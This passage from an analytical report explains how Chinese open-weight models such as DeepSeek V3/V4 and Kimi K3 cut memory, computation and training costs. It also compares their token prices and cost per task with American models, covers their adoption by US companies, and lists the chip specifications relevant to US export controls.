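This equals the 70.272 KB that Zhao and colleagues give for V3. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives matching figures for a single layer: 65,536 bytes with ordinary attention and 1,152 with latent attention, a 57-fold reduction. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from about 512 GB to 9 GB. For comparison, an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory.

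DeepSeek's advantage over its competitors was smaller than 57-fold, because few of them still used ordinary attention. Llama and Qwen models already saved memory by having groups of heads share keys and values. Qwen-2.5 72B needs 328 KB per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB, about five and seven times as much as V3.

DeepSeek reports that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention. It adds matrices to train and extra steps to run. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out that sharing and latent methods both make each token's entry in the cache smaller, but a text twice as long still needs twice the memory.

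Latent attention also leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. Moonshot kept latent attention for Kimi K2 but used 64 heads instead of V3's 128 to reduce computation on long tasks. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), using 128 heads would have added 83% to the inference computation on a text of 128,000 tokens, while lowering the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

### Sparse attention in DeepSeek V3.2 and V4

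If a model compares every token with all earlier ones, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many. Sparse attention avoids most of these comparisons by selecting a limited number of earlier tokens to compare with each new one.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra component, the "lightning indexer", that makes the selection. For a new token t and an earlier token s, it computes the score

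I(t, s) = Σ w(t, j) × max(0, q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q and k are the indexer's short queries and keys, the sum runs over its few heads j, and w is the weight of each head. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a text of 131,072 tokens, that is one token in 64. The indexer still scores all the earlier tokens, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but each score takes far less computation than a full comparison.

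DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how much weight full attention would give each token. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used in V3's original training. If each token had cost as much as in V3's earlier training on long texts, the conversion would have cost about $1.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. The true cost was probably lower, because sparse attention also makes training cheaper.

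The change did little harm to quality. DeepSeek found no substantial loss on its own tests, and people rated the two models' answers about equally in blind comparisons on the Chatbot Arena website. On an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher.

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested how far V3.2's indexing could be reduced before accuracy suffered on three long-text benchmarks. Cutting it to an eighth of the original did not measurably change the scores. At one thirty-second of the original, the score on the hardest-hit benchmark fell by about 30 points, or by about 5 if the researchers retrained the indexer first.

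V4 compresses the text as well as selecting from it. Some layers merge every four tokens into one cache entry, then use an indexer to choose which entries to read. V4-Pro reads the top 1,024. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer stores 250,000 entries and the second about 7,800. Both also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most. The smaller V4-Flash has 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

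At V3's 70 KB per token, the cache for a million-token text would take up 70 GB, almost all of an H100's memory. DeepSeek estimates that at that length V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its computation for each new token, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 7% of V3.2's cache and 10% of its computation.

Merging 128 tokens into one entry must lose some detail. That might explain why V4 Pro did much worse than Gemini in the scattered-facts test that Mozilla cited, although the two models differ in many other ways. Lambda, a cloud company, noted in its post on *DeepSeek-V4* that the gains on long-text benchmarks were inconsistent.

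The design also makes the model harder to run. Inference is commonly sped up with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Some versions draft several alternative continuations. In V4 a cache entry can mix several tokens, so its contents depend on which continuation came before it. The method in *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) therefore has to keep the compressed cache consistent with each continuation. *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive* warns that systems built for ordinary attention could need substantial re-engineering.

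### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Moonshot went further with K3 and replaced the growing cache in most layers with a memory of fixed size. Each head in these layers keeps a single table, or matrix, S, of 128 by 128 numbers. In the simplest form of this method, known as linear attention, the layer adds each new token's key k and value v to the matrix and reads it with the query q:

S(new) = S(old) + k vᵀ

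output = qᵀ S(new)

Multiplying q by k vᵀ gives (q · k) v, which is the token's value weighted by how well its key matches the query. Multiplying q by the matrix therefore gives the weighted sum that attention needs, so the model doesn't have to store the tokens separately. Each new token takes the same amount of computation at the start of a text as after a million tokens.

The drawback is that a 128-row matrix can keep at most 128 keys fully distinct, so in a longer text the stored values start to mix. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, reduces this mixing in three steps. For each new token, it fades the old contents at a separate rate for each row, removes most of what the matrix already holds under the token's key, and then writes in the new value. Even so, the layer cannot reliably recover an exact word from far back in the text.

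K3 therefore keeps full latent attention in 24 of its 93 layers and uses the fixed-size memory in the other 69. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the 24 layers store about 27 KB per token, compared with about 105 KB if all 93 used latent attention, and the other 69 take up a fixed 222 MB per request. A million-token text therefore needs about 28 GB instead of 107 GB, but a request shorter than about 2,900 tokens uses more memory than it would with latent attention in every layer.

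Moonshot also had to write new software for the design. AI chips are fastest when they multiply large matrices, but updating a memory one token at a time involves only small operations, so Moonshot's code processes tokens in blocks of 16. The design also makes it harder to reuse earlier computation. When two requests start with the same text, an ordinary system can reuse the cached entries up to the point where the requests differ. A fixed-size memory mixes all the earlier tokens together, so the system has to save copies of it as it processes the text. Moonshot contributed code for this to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

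In November, Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention in K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the model keeps K3's 69 linear-attention layers and uses sparse attention in the other 24, selecting up to 2,048 tokens. K3 also introduced "attention residuals", which let each layer draw selectively on earlier ones. These increase computation by about 4% in training and 2% in inference, in return for a small gain in quality.

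### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers can also store each number in fewer bits. Many models use a 16-bit format. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, an 8-bit format that halves the memory each number takes and in theory doubles the speed of multiplication. The version of FP8 that DeepSeek chose can represent only eight values between 1 and 2, so small rounding errors are unavoidable.

To fit a set of numbers into FP8, the software scales them all so that the largest just fits. If one number is thousands of times larger than the rest, this pushes the others towards zero, where many of them round to the same value. DeepSeek reduced this loss of precision by giving each run of 128 intermediate results, and each block of 128 by 128 weights, its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only its own group.

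The chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when summing FP8 products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive operations, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

DeepSeek tested FP8 training on two smaller models, training each in both FP8 and a 16-bit format on about a trillion tokens. The training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit error, which is about as much as training runs vary by chance. DeepSeek did not train V3 itself in both formats, so the evidence for the full-size model is indirect.

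The newest models use four bits for many of their weights. V4 stores its routed experts this way, and K3 stores its weights this way too. Rounding a finished model's weights to four bits can damage it, so both companies simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so the model could adapt. At half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, instead of the 2.8 they would need at one byte each. The savings so far are mainly in memory. DeepSeek notes that current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be about a third more efficient at it.

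### The $5.576 million figure for DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. It calculated the training cost by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 each.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
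| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

A standard rule of thumb makes it possible to check whether so few hours could have been enough. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model forwards and four to work backwards and adjust the weights. For V3's initial training, this gives:

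6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that computation comes to about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip. An H100 can do about 990 trillion per second in a 16-bit format, and an H800 is about as fast at this arithmetic. DeepSeek would have needed about 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, or about 17% of their FP8 peak. Those rates are ordinary for a large training run, so the reported hours are believable. Anyone can count V3's active parameters in the published weights, but readers have to trust DeepSeek for the number of training tokens and the chip-hours.

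Most of the saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much computation to train on the same number of tokens. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, lists 30.84 million H100 hours, about 11 times DeepSeek-V3's total GPU hours.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the $5.576 million excludes earlier research and trial experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure would also exclude failed attempts before the final run. DeepSeek did not have to restart any part of that run, but a company usually achieves this only after many smaller runs have gone wrong. The figure also omits the cost of staff and of collecting and cleaning the data.

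The figure also excludes the cost of owning the chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, with another $944 million in operating costs. DeepSeek has not confirmed those numbers, and they cover all of the two companies' computing, not just V3. If they are even roughly right, DeepSeek needed hundreds of times as much money to become capable of training V3 as it spent on the final training run.

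DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of an internal model from the R1 series. The figure for V3's training probably leaves out the computation used to train that internal model, because V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours. The figure also would not show any computation saved by using outputs from US models, which is a separate dispute.

R1's published cost has the same limits. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put it at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 chip-hours at the same rate of $2 an hour. This covers the training that turned V3's base model into R1, including an experimental version called R1-Zero, but not the training of V3 itself. Together, the two models cost about $5.9 million in chip time.

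Much of the criticism of these numbers is about how people used them. Comparing the chip time for one successful run with an American company's total budget is misleading. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a fairer comparison in a January 2025 essay. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched on some tests, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He argued that V3, which came out later, cost about as much as one should expect given the steady fall in training costs. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but he was comparing one model's training cost with another's. On his figures, V3 was several times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, perhaps ten times, partly because it came out later.

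### Training costs after V3

The last column below shows rough estimates, based on the same rule of thumb, of what the initial training of three later models cost, assuming V3's cost per operation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost at V3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
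| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.0 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $15.7 million |

These are estimates of chip time, and they leave out everything V3's figure leaves out. They also assume the same chips, rental price and efficiency, none of which is certain. Still, V4-Pro's initial training probably cost around three times as much as V3's. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it needs nearly three times as much computation per token as V3.

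Initial training also makes up a smaller share of the total training cost than it used to, so estimates based only on it miss more of the cost of newer models. Post-training took about 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training as on initial training, and it blamed open models' weakness on hard tasks on low spending on post-training.

Moonshot says in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. That estimate combines the effects of architectural changes, better data and better training methods, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Moonshot used the gain to train a much larger model, so K3 still wasn't cheap.

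### How much of the saving is particular to China

Most of these methods are also used outside China. Google researchers built large mixtures of experts years before DeepSeek existed. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, is a mixture of experts with 4-bit weights, and Thinking Machines Lab, another American company, has released Inkling, a mixture of experts with 975 billion parameters. According to Raschka, K3 shortens the vectors sent to its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

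American developers also combine full attention with fixed-size memories. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron-H, whose largest version has 54 layers with a fixed-size memory and only 10 with full attention. Its proportion of fixed-size memory layers is higher than in K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which both have about three for each full-attention layer. Low-precision arithmetic depends on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips directly support the kind of small-group scaling that DeepSeek had to implement in its own code.

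DeepSeek originated latent attention and the indexer-based sparse attention in V3.2. It published both in detail, so US companies can use them too. It isn't publicly known whether the leading US companies do, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable descriptions of their closed models. They may already have equivalent methods, in which case the Chinese models' efficiency would seem unusual mainly because their methods are public.

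The clearest Chinese contribution may be fitting large models onto limited hardware. DeepSeek had a strong reason to make its chips exchange data while they computed, because the H800's links were slower than those on the chips its American competitors could buy. Chinese companies also quickly adopt each other's published designs. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines that method with Moonshot's linear attention.

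## Price per token, cost per task and who uses the models

Chinese open-weight models mostly have lower token prices than the leading American models, but customers save less than the price gap because some Chinese models use many more tokens to finish a task. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less per task than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By November, American models had the best scores at any given cost per task on one widely used index. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor all use Chinese models, but the models' total use is unknown because companies that run downloaded weights on their own servers usually pay the developer nothing.

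### List price, cost per task and the supplier's own cost

The list price is what a seller charges for tokens, usually quoted in dollars per million. Sellers charge one rate for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which includes any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Most give a large discount on cached input, which is text the system has already processed and kept in its KV cache. The discount matters a lot for coding agents because they resend most of the same text at every step.

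Cost per task is the total price of the tokens a model uses to finish a job. A model with a low list price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many tokens to reason. The supplier's own cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and networks to produce the tokens. A supplier can sell above or below that cost, so a low price alone doesn't show that a model is cheap to run.

### CAISI's cost comparison

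CAISI, which put V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, also compared the cost of using V4 with that of a US model. It excluded US models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model with a slightly lower ability score than V4's.

For each benchmark, CAISI compared what V4 and GPT-5.4 mini cost at their developers' list prices on the tasks both had solved. It left out PortBench, because its cost method could not yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, for which it had no GPT-5.4 mini result. V4 was cheaper on five of the other seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

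V4's cached input tokens cost about a fifth as much as GPT-5.4 mini's and its output tokens cost 23% less, but its new input tokens cost more than twice as much. The table shows what a hypothetical coding task with 200,000 cached input tokens, 20,000 new input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost at the prices CAISI used.

| Tokens | V4 Pro, price per million | V4 Pro, cost | GPT-5.4 mini, price per million | GPT-5.4 mini, cost |
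|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 cached input | $0.0145 | 0.29 cents | $0.075 | 1.50 cents |
| 20,000 new input | $1.74 | 3.48 cents | $0.75 | 1.50 cents |
| 10,000 output | $3.48 | 3.48 cents | $4.50 | 4.50 cents |
| Total | | 7.25 cents | | 7.50 cents |

The two models cost almost the same here because they use the same number of tokens. If V4 wrote 20,000 tokens of output instead of 10,000, its cost would rise to 10.73 cents, 43% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. If only GPT-5.4 mini's output doubled, it would cost 12 cents and V4 would be 40% cheaper. Differences this large in output length could produce most of the range CAISI found.

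When choosing the American model, CAISI removed models with high token prices before measuring their cost per task, so a model that charged more per token but needed far fewer tokens would have been excluded. The comparison also counted only the tasks that both models solved, which left out the cost of failed attempts that customers still have to pay for.

### Whether Chinese prices are rising

The prices CAISI used were soon out of date. In May, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% discount on V4, according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. At a quarter of its April prices, V4 would have been 65% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini even on the benchmark where it had been 41% more expensive.

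Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek不再白菜价？*, reported that the "permanent" discount ended on 17 August, when DeepSeek raised V4 Pro's peak prices. The price per million tokens rose from 6 yuan to 27 for output, from 3 yuan to 9 for new input, and twelvefold, from 0.025 yuan to 0.3, for cached input. Off-peak prices are half as high. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, so a nine-to-five working day on the US mainland is entirely off-peak.

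For the constructed task, this rise roughly cancelled the May discount at peak hours. At a constant exchange rate, the task would have cost 7.3 cents in April, 1.8 cents after the May cut, and 7.4 cents at peak hours from 17 August. Outside peak hours it would have cost 3.7 cents, about half the April figure.

Other Chinese developers raised prices too. TMTPost's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* contrasted DeepSeek's cuts with price rises at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and linked both to the high cost of computing. Moonshot charged more than 3.5 times as much for Kimi K3's output as for its predecessor's, according to Huxiu's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026). *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported that leading Chinese developers were also introducing new commercial licences to earn more from their models.

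American companies cut prices in the same weeks. OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens, initially for three months. It also cut the price of its small model Luna by 80%. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% increase for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI said it had made its models more efficient, but Huxiu reported a widespread view that the companies were responding to cheap Chinese models and to each other.

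Prices for Chinese models fell again in the autumn. DeepSeek cut prices in September when it released V4.1 Flash, whose KV cache takes up a quarter as much of the chips' fast memory as the previous generation's. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, priced about a third lower than K3.

The next table gives list prices per million tokens. The K3 prices are calculated from that one-third reduction, and the DeepSeek prices are converted from yuan.

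| Model | Date of price | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about $3 | about $15 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | August 2026 | about $1.30 | about $3.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | August 2026 | about $0.65 | about $1.95 |

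Moonshot's K3.1 Pro launched at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison noted at the time. OpenAI kept its price unchanged for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. A million input tokens plus a million output tokens cost $0.75 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash outside peak hours, a sixteenth of K3.1 Pro's $12, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). MiniMax's M3.1 Flash also cost $0.75.

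Prices for the strongest Chinese models therefore rose in the summer of 2026 and have since come partway back down. Over the longer term, prices have fallen steeply. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or by half about every seven and a half months.

Prices differ widely between Chinese companies, partly because the companies set them in different ways. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), adapted from reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost, says that DeepSeek and Xiaomi add a profit to the cost of running the service, while most others, including Moonshot, base the price on where they want a model to stand among its competitors. Moonshot wants Kimi to compete on performance.

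### What the models cost per task

Artificial Analysis measures the cost of running its Intelligence Index on each model. For each test, it adds up the cost of input, cached input, reasoning and answer tokens, divides the total by the number of tasks, and weights the result by the test's share of the index.

A model that writes few tokens can make up for a high token price. GPT-6 Astra's list price was $10 for input and $50 for output, but it wrote only 42 million output tokens over the whole index, against a median of 62 million for comparable models. Each task cost $1.67, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro had token prices a fifth of Astra's, but each task cost $2.11 when Artificial Analysis tested it on a later version of the index. It wrote 150 million tokens, against a median of 87 million.

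The two dollar figures are not directly comparable because the versions contain different tests. Astra's cost rose to $6.24 per task on the October version. A fairer comparison is between each model and the others on the same version. On that basis, Astra generated about a third less output than the median model, and K3.1 Pro generated 72% more. Huxiu reported complaints from some Moonshot customers that a single 3D modelling job could use up a user's whole allowance.

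Artificial Analysis (2026) found that costs on the October version varied more than thirteenfold among ten leading models, from $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Changing the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, changed a single model's cost by almost as much.

| Model | Effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
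| GPT-6 Astra | maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 35 | $0.98 |

K3.1 Pro scored 46 on this version, nine points below GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same list price. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 32. Even on low effort, Opus 5.5 scored higher than both, at a cost of just under a dollar per task.

In November the comparison got worse for the Chinese models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) plotted scores against cost per task and identified the models that no other model beat on both. All of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so for every Chinese model in the comparison, some American model scored at least as well at the same or lower cost. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost per task, or roughly 94 cents.

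This result applies to the index's mix of difficult research, coding and office tasks. A company that needs short summaries of customer calls could get good enough results from a much smaller model, with quite different costs. Artificial Analysis also uses sellers' API prices, so its figures don't show what a company would save by running open weights on its own chips.

### How rival hosts push prices down

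Anyone with enough chips can download the weights of an open model and sell access to it. A host doesn't have to earn back the cost of training, so it can make a profit at any price above its running costs. If the developer charges much more than that, customers can move to a host and keep using the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, decide which cloud companies can sell access to their closed models.

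*Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex.ai, 2026) listed 26 companies selling Kimi K3 on 5 October 2026. The lowest prices per million tokens were $0.652 for input, less than a quarter of Moonshot's original price, and $9 for output. Companies in China also compete on price to sell DeepSeek's models. Tencent's cloud division cut its prices for the V4 series by up to 97.5% in June, a month after DeepSeek cut its own.

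ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Moonshot as the only seller of K3.1 Pro on launch day, at $2 for input and $10 for output. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within two weeks, so it probably expected rival sellers soon. That could help explain why it charged less for the better model, although improved efficiency and OpenAI's price cuts are also plausible reasons.

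The host with the lowest advertised price isn't always the cheapest to use. Relace, which had the lowest input price for K3, charged $0.45 for cached input and $13 for output. The constructed task from earlier would cost about 23 cents there, but 18 cents on K3.1 Pro at Moonshot's prices, because Moonshot charged only $0.20 for cached input. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability. InferenceNet's prices were close to Relace's, but it took 58 seconds to start answering and then produced seven tokens a second. Relace was much faster, but it was available only 90.1% of the time.

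Licences can limit this competition. K3's licence requires larger hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could use that agreement to ask for a share of their revenue. DeepSeek cannot do this under its MIT licence.

### Do the low prices depend on losses or state support?

In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote that the main Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and get help from government investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. If so, American developers are competing partly against Chinese state money, and customers could face much higher prices once the support ends.

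The best evidence against this concerns DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that the API business aims to earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months, according to Zhou. Equipment that lasts five years, or 60 months, would then bring in six times what it cost. If equipment were the only expense, the gross margin, meaning the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, would be:

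1 − 10/60 = 83.3%

The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's actual margin was 82.9% for the first seven months of 2026, a period that includes the 75% discount. If the figure is right, DeepSeek was making a large profit on its tokens even while its prices were very low. But the figure comes from unnamed insiders and excludes the costs of research, salaries and training. DeepSeek could therefore have had this gross margin and still made heavy losses overall, as the committees claim.

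Margins are probably lower elsewhere. Huxiu put those of Chinese developers' API businesses at 20% to 40%, without a breakdown by company. Moonshot's are harder to judge because K3 is so large. Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia products, ran K3 on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and processed about 4.05 million input tokens and 4.05 million output tokens an hour. One cloud company rents these chips for $8.99 an hour each, so the cost of a million tokens of each kind would be:

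8 × $8.99 / 4.05 ≈ $17.76

That is almost exactly what Moonshot charged for K3, and well above the $12 it charges for K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. The calculation probably overstates Moonshot's costs by a lot, so it doesn't show that Moonshot loses money on its newest model. It uses a retail rental price, and Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips, which can serve many users far more efficiently than eight.

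Several outside hosts sell K3 for less than Moonshot originally charged, even though they have to pay for their own chips. This suggests that companies can run the models at these prices without Chinese state support, although young hosting companies may be selling below cost to win customers.

State support could still matter for training. Hosts get the weights free or for a licence fee, so whoever pays for training also helps keep the hosts' prices down. Moonshot now has substantial income from customers. Its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August, up from $300 million in June, according to figures that Huxiu attributes to Bloomberg, and it earns more abroad than in China. It is not publicly known whether this revenue covers Moonshot's research and training costs.

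### Counting the users

Public estimates of how widely people use Chinese models rely mainly on downloads and on traffic through intermediaries. The House report found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading website for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use because a student may download a model and never open it, automated software may fetch the same files many times, and a large company can download a model once and use it to serve millions of customers.

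OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the models they choose, publishes usage figures. Mozilla found that eight of its ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. In October the top three models by tokens were all Chinese, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

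These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so it is likely to attract developers looking for low prices, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also makes a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same work appear twice as popular. DeepSeek's lead in requests is better evidence, because a request counts once however long the answer is.

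Traffic at hosting companies also suggests heavy use of open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, the American host that Cursor used for Kimi K2.5, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, but the two figures are months apart, and Fireworks also hosts models from outside China. Cloutier and colleagues think that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that the more recent GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow.

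Surveys can include companies that run models privately. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers said they used open models and 71% said they used closed ones, with half using both. Open models reached live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The survey counts open models from every country, so its figures don't measure how many developers use Chinese ones.

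Self-hosted use is the hardest to count. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They spend money on chips and cloud services, mostly from American companies, so a ranking of AI developers by revenue would not capture their use of Chinese models. Derivatives sold under a new name, like Cursor's Composer 2, are just as easy to miss.

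### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House investigation gives the most detailed account of how individual American companies use the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

Airbnb has described its dependence on Qwen in different ways. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the model, according to Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In November 2026, with Congress investigating, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones. The statements could both be true if Airbnb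 relied heavily on Qwen for customer service and used other models for everything else, but the company also had more reason to play down its use of Qwen once it was under investigation.

DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tested models made by six or more Chinese companies. It reported "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 to run each one. All 25 could have cost as little as $125,000, so the number of families is weak evidence of how much DoorDash depends on them. One of its co-founders has said the company sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi.

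DoorDash estimates that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). The committees' warning about dependence therefore applies mainly to a small part of DoorDash's use.

Cursor's developer, Anysphere, told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has not announced a decision or a timetable. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, so xAI could now supply base models for Cursor.

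## The chips the models need, and US export controls on them

Chinese developers have built models that need fewer chips, but they have trained them on expensive ones. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 that American companies were buying, and a White House official alleges that Moonshot trained its models on much newer Nvidia chips. Since 2022, the US has required licences to export the best AI chips to China. By the end of 2025, China still had perhaps a tenth as much computing capacity as the main American chip designers had sold worldwide, and smugglers had probably brought in about a third of China's capacity.

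### Chips for training and chips for inference

Training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, because thousands of chips each work on part of the data and then combine their results before the next step. During inference, the finished model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the active weights from memory but do little arithmetic with them, so how fast the model writes depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

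The Nvidia figures below are the company's specifications, while those for Huawei's Ascend 910C are estimates, mainly from SemiAnalysis. The last column is total processing performance (TPP), the rating used in US export rules, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) | TPP |
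|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2,000 | 600 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 80 GB | 3,350 | 400 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4,000 | 900 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4,800 | 900 | 15,824 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | 288 GB | 8,000 | 1,800 | about 54,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 128 GB | 3,200 | about 780 | about 12,500 |

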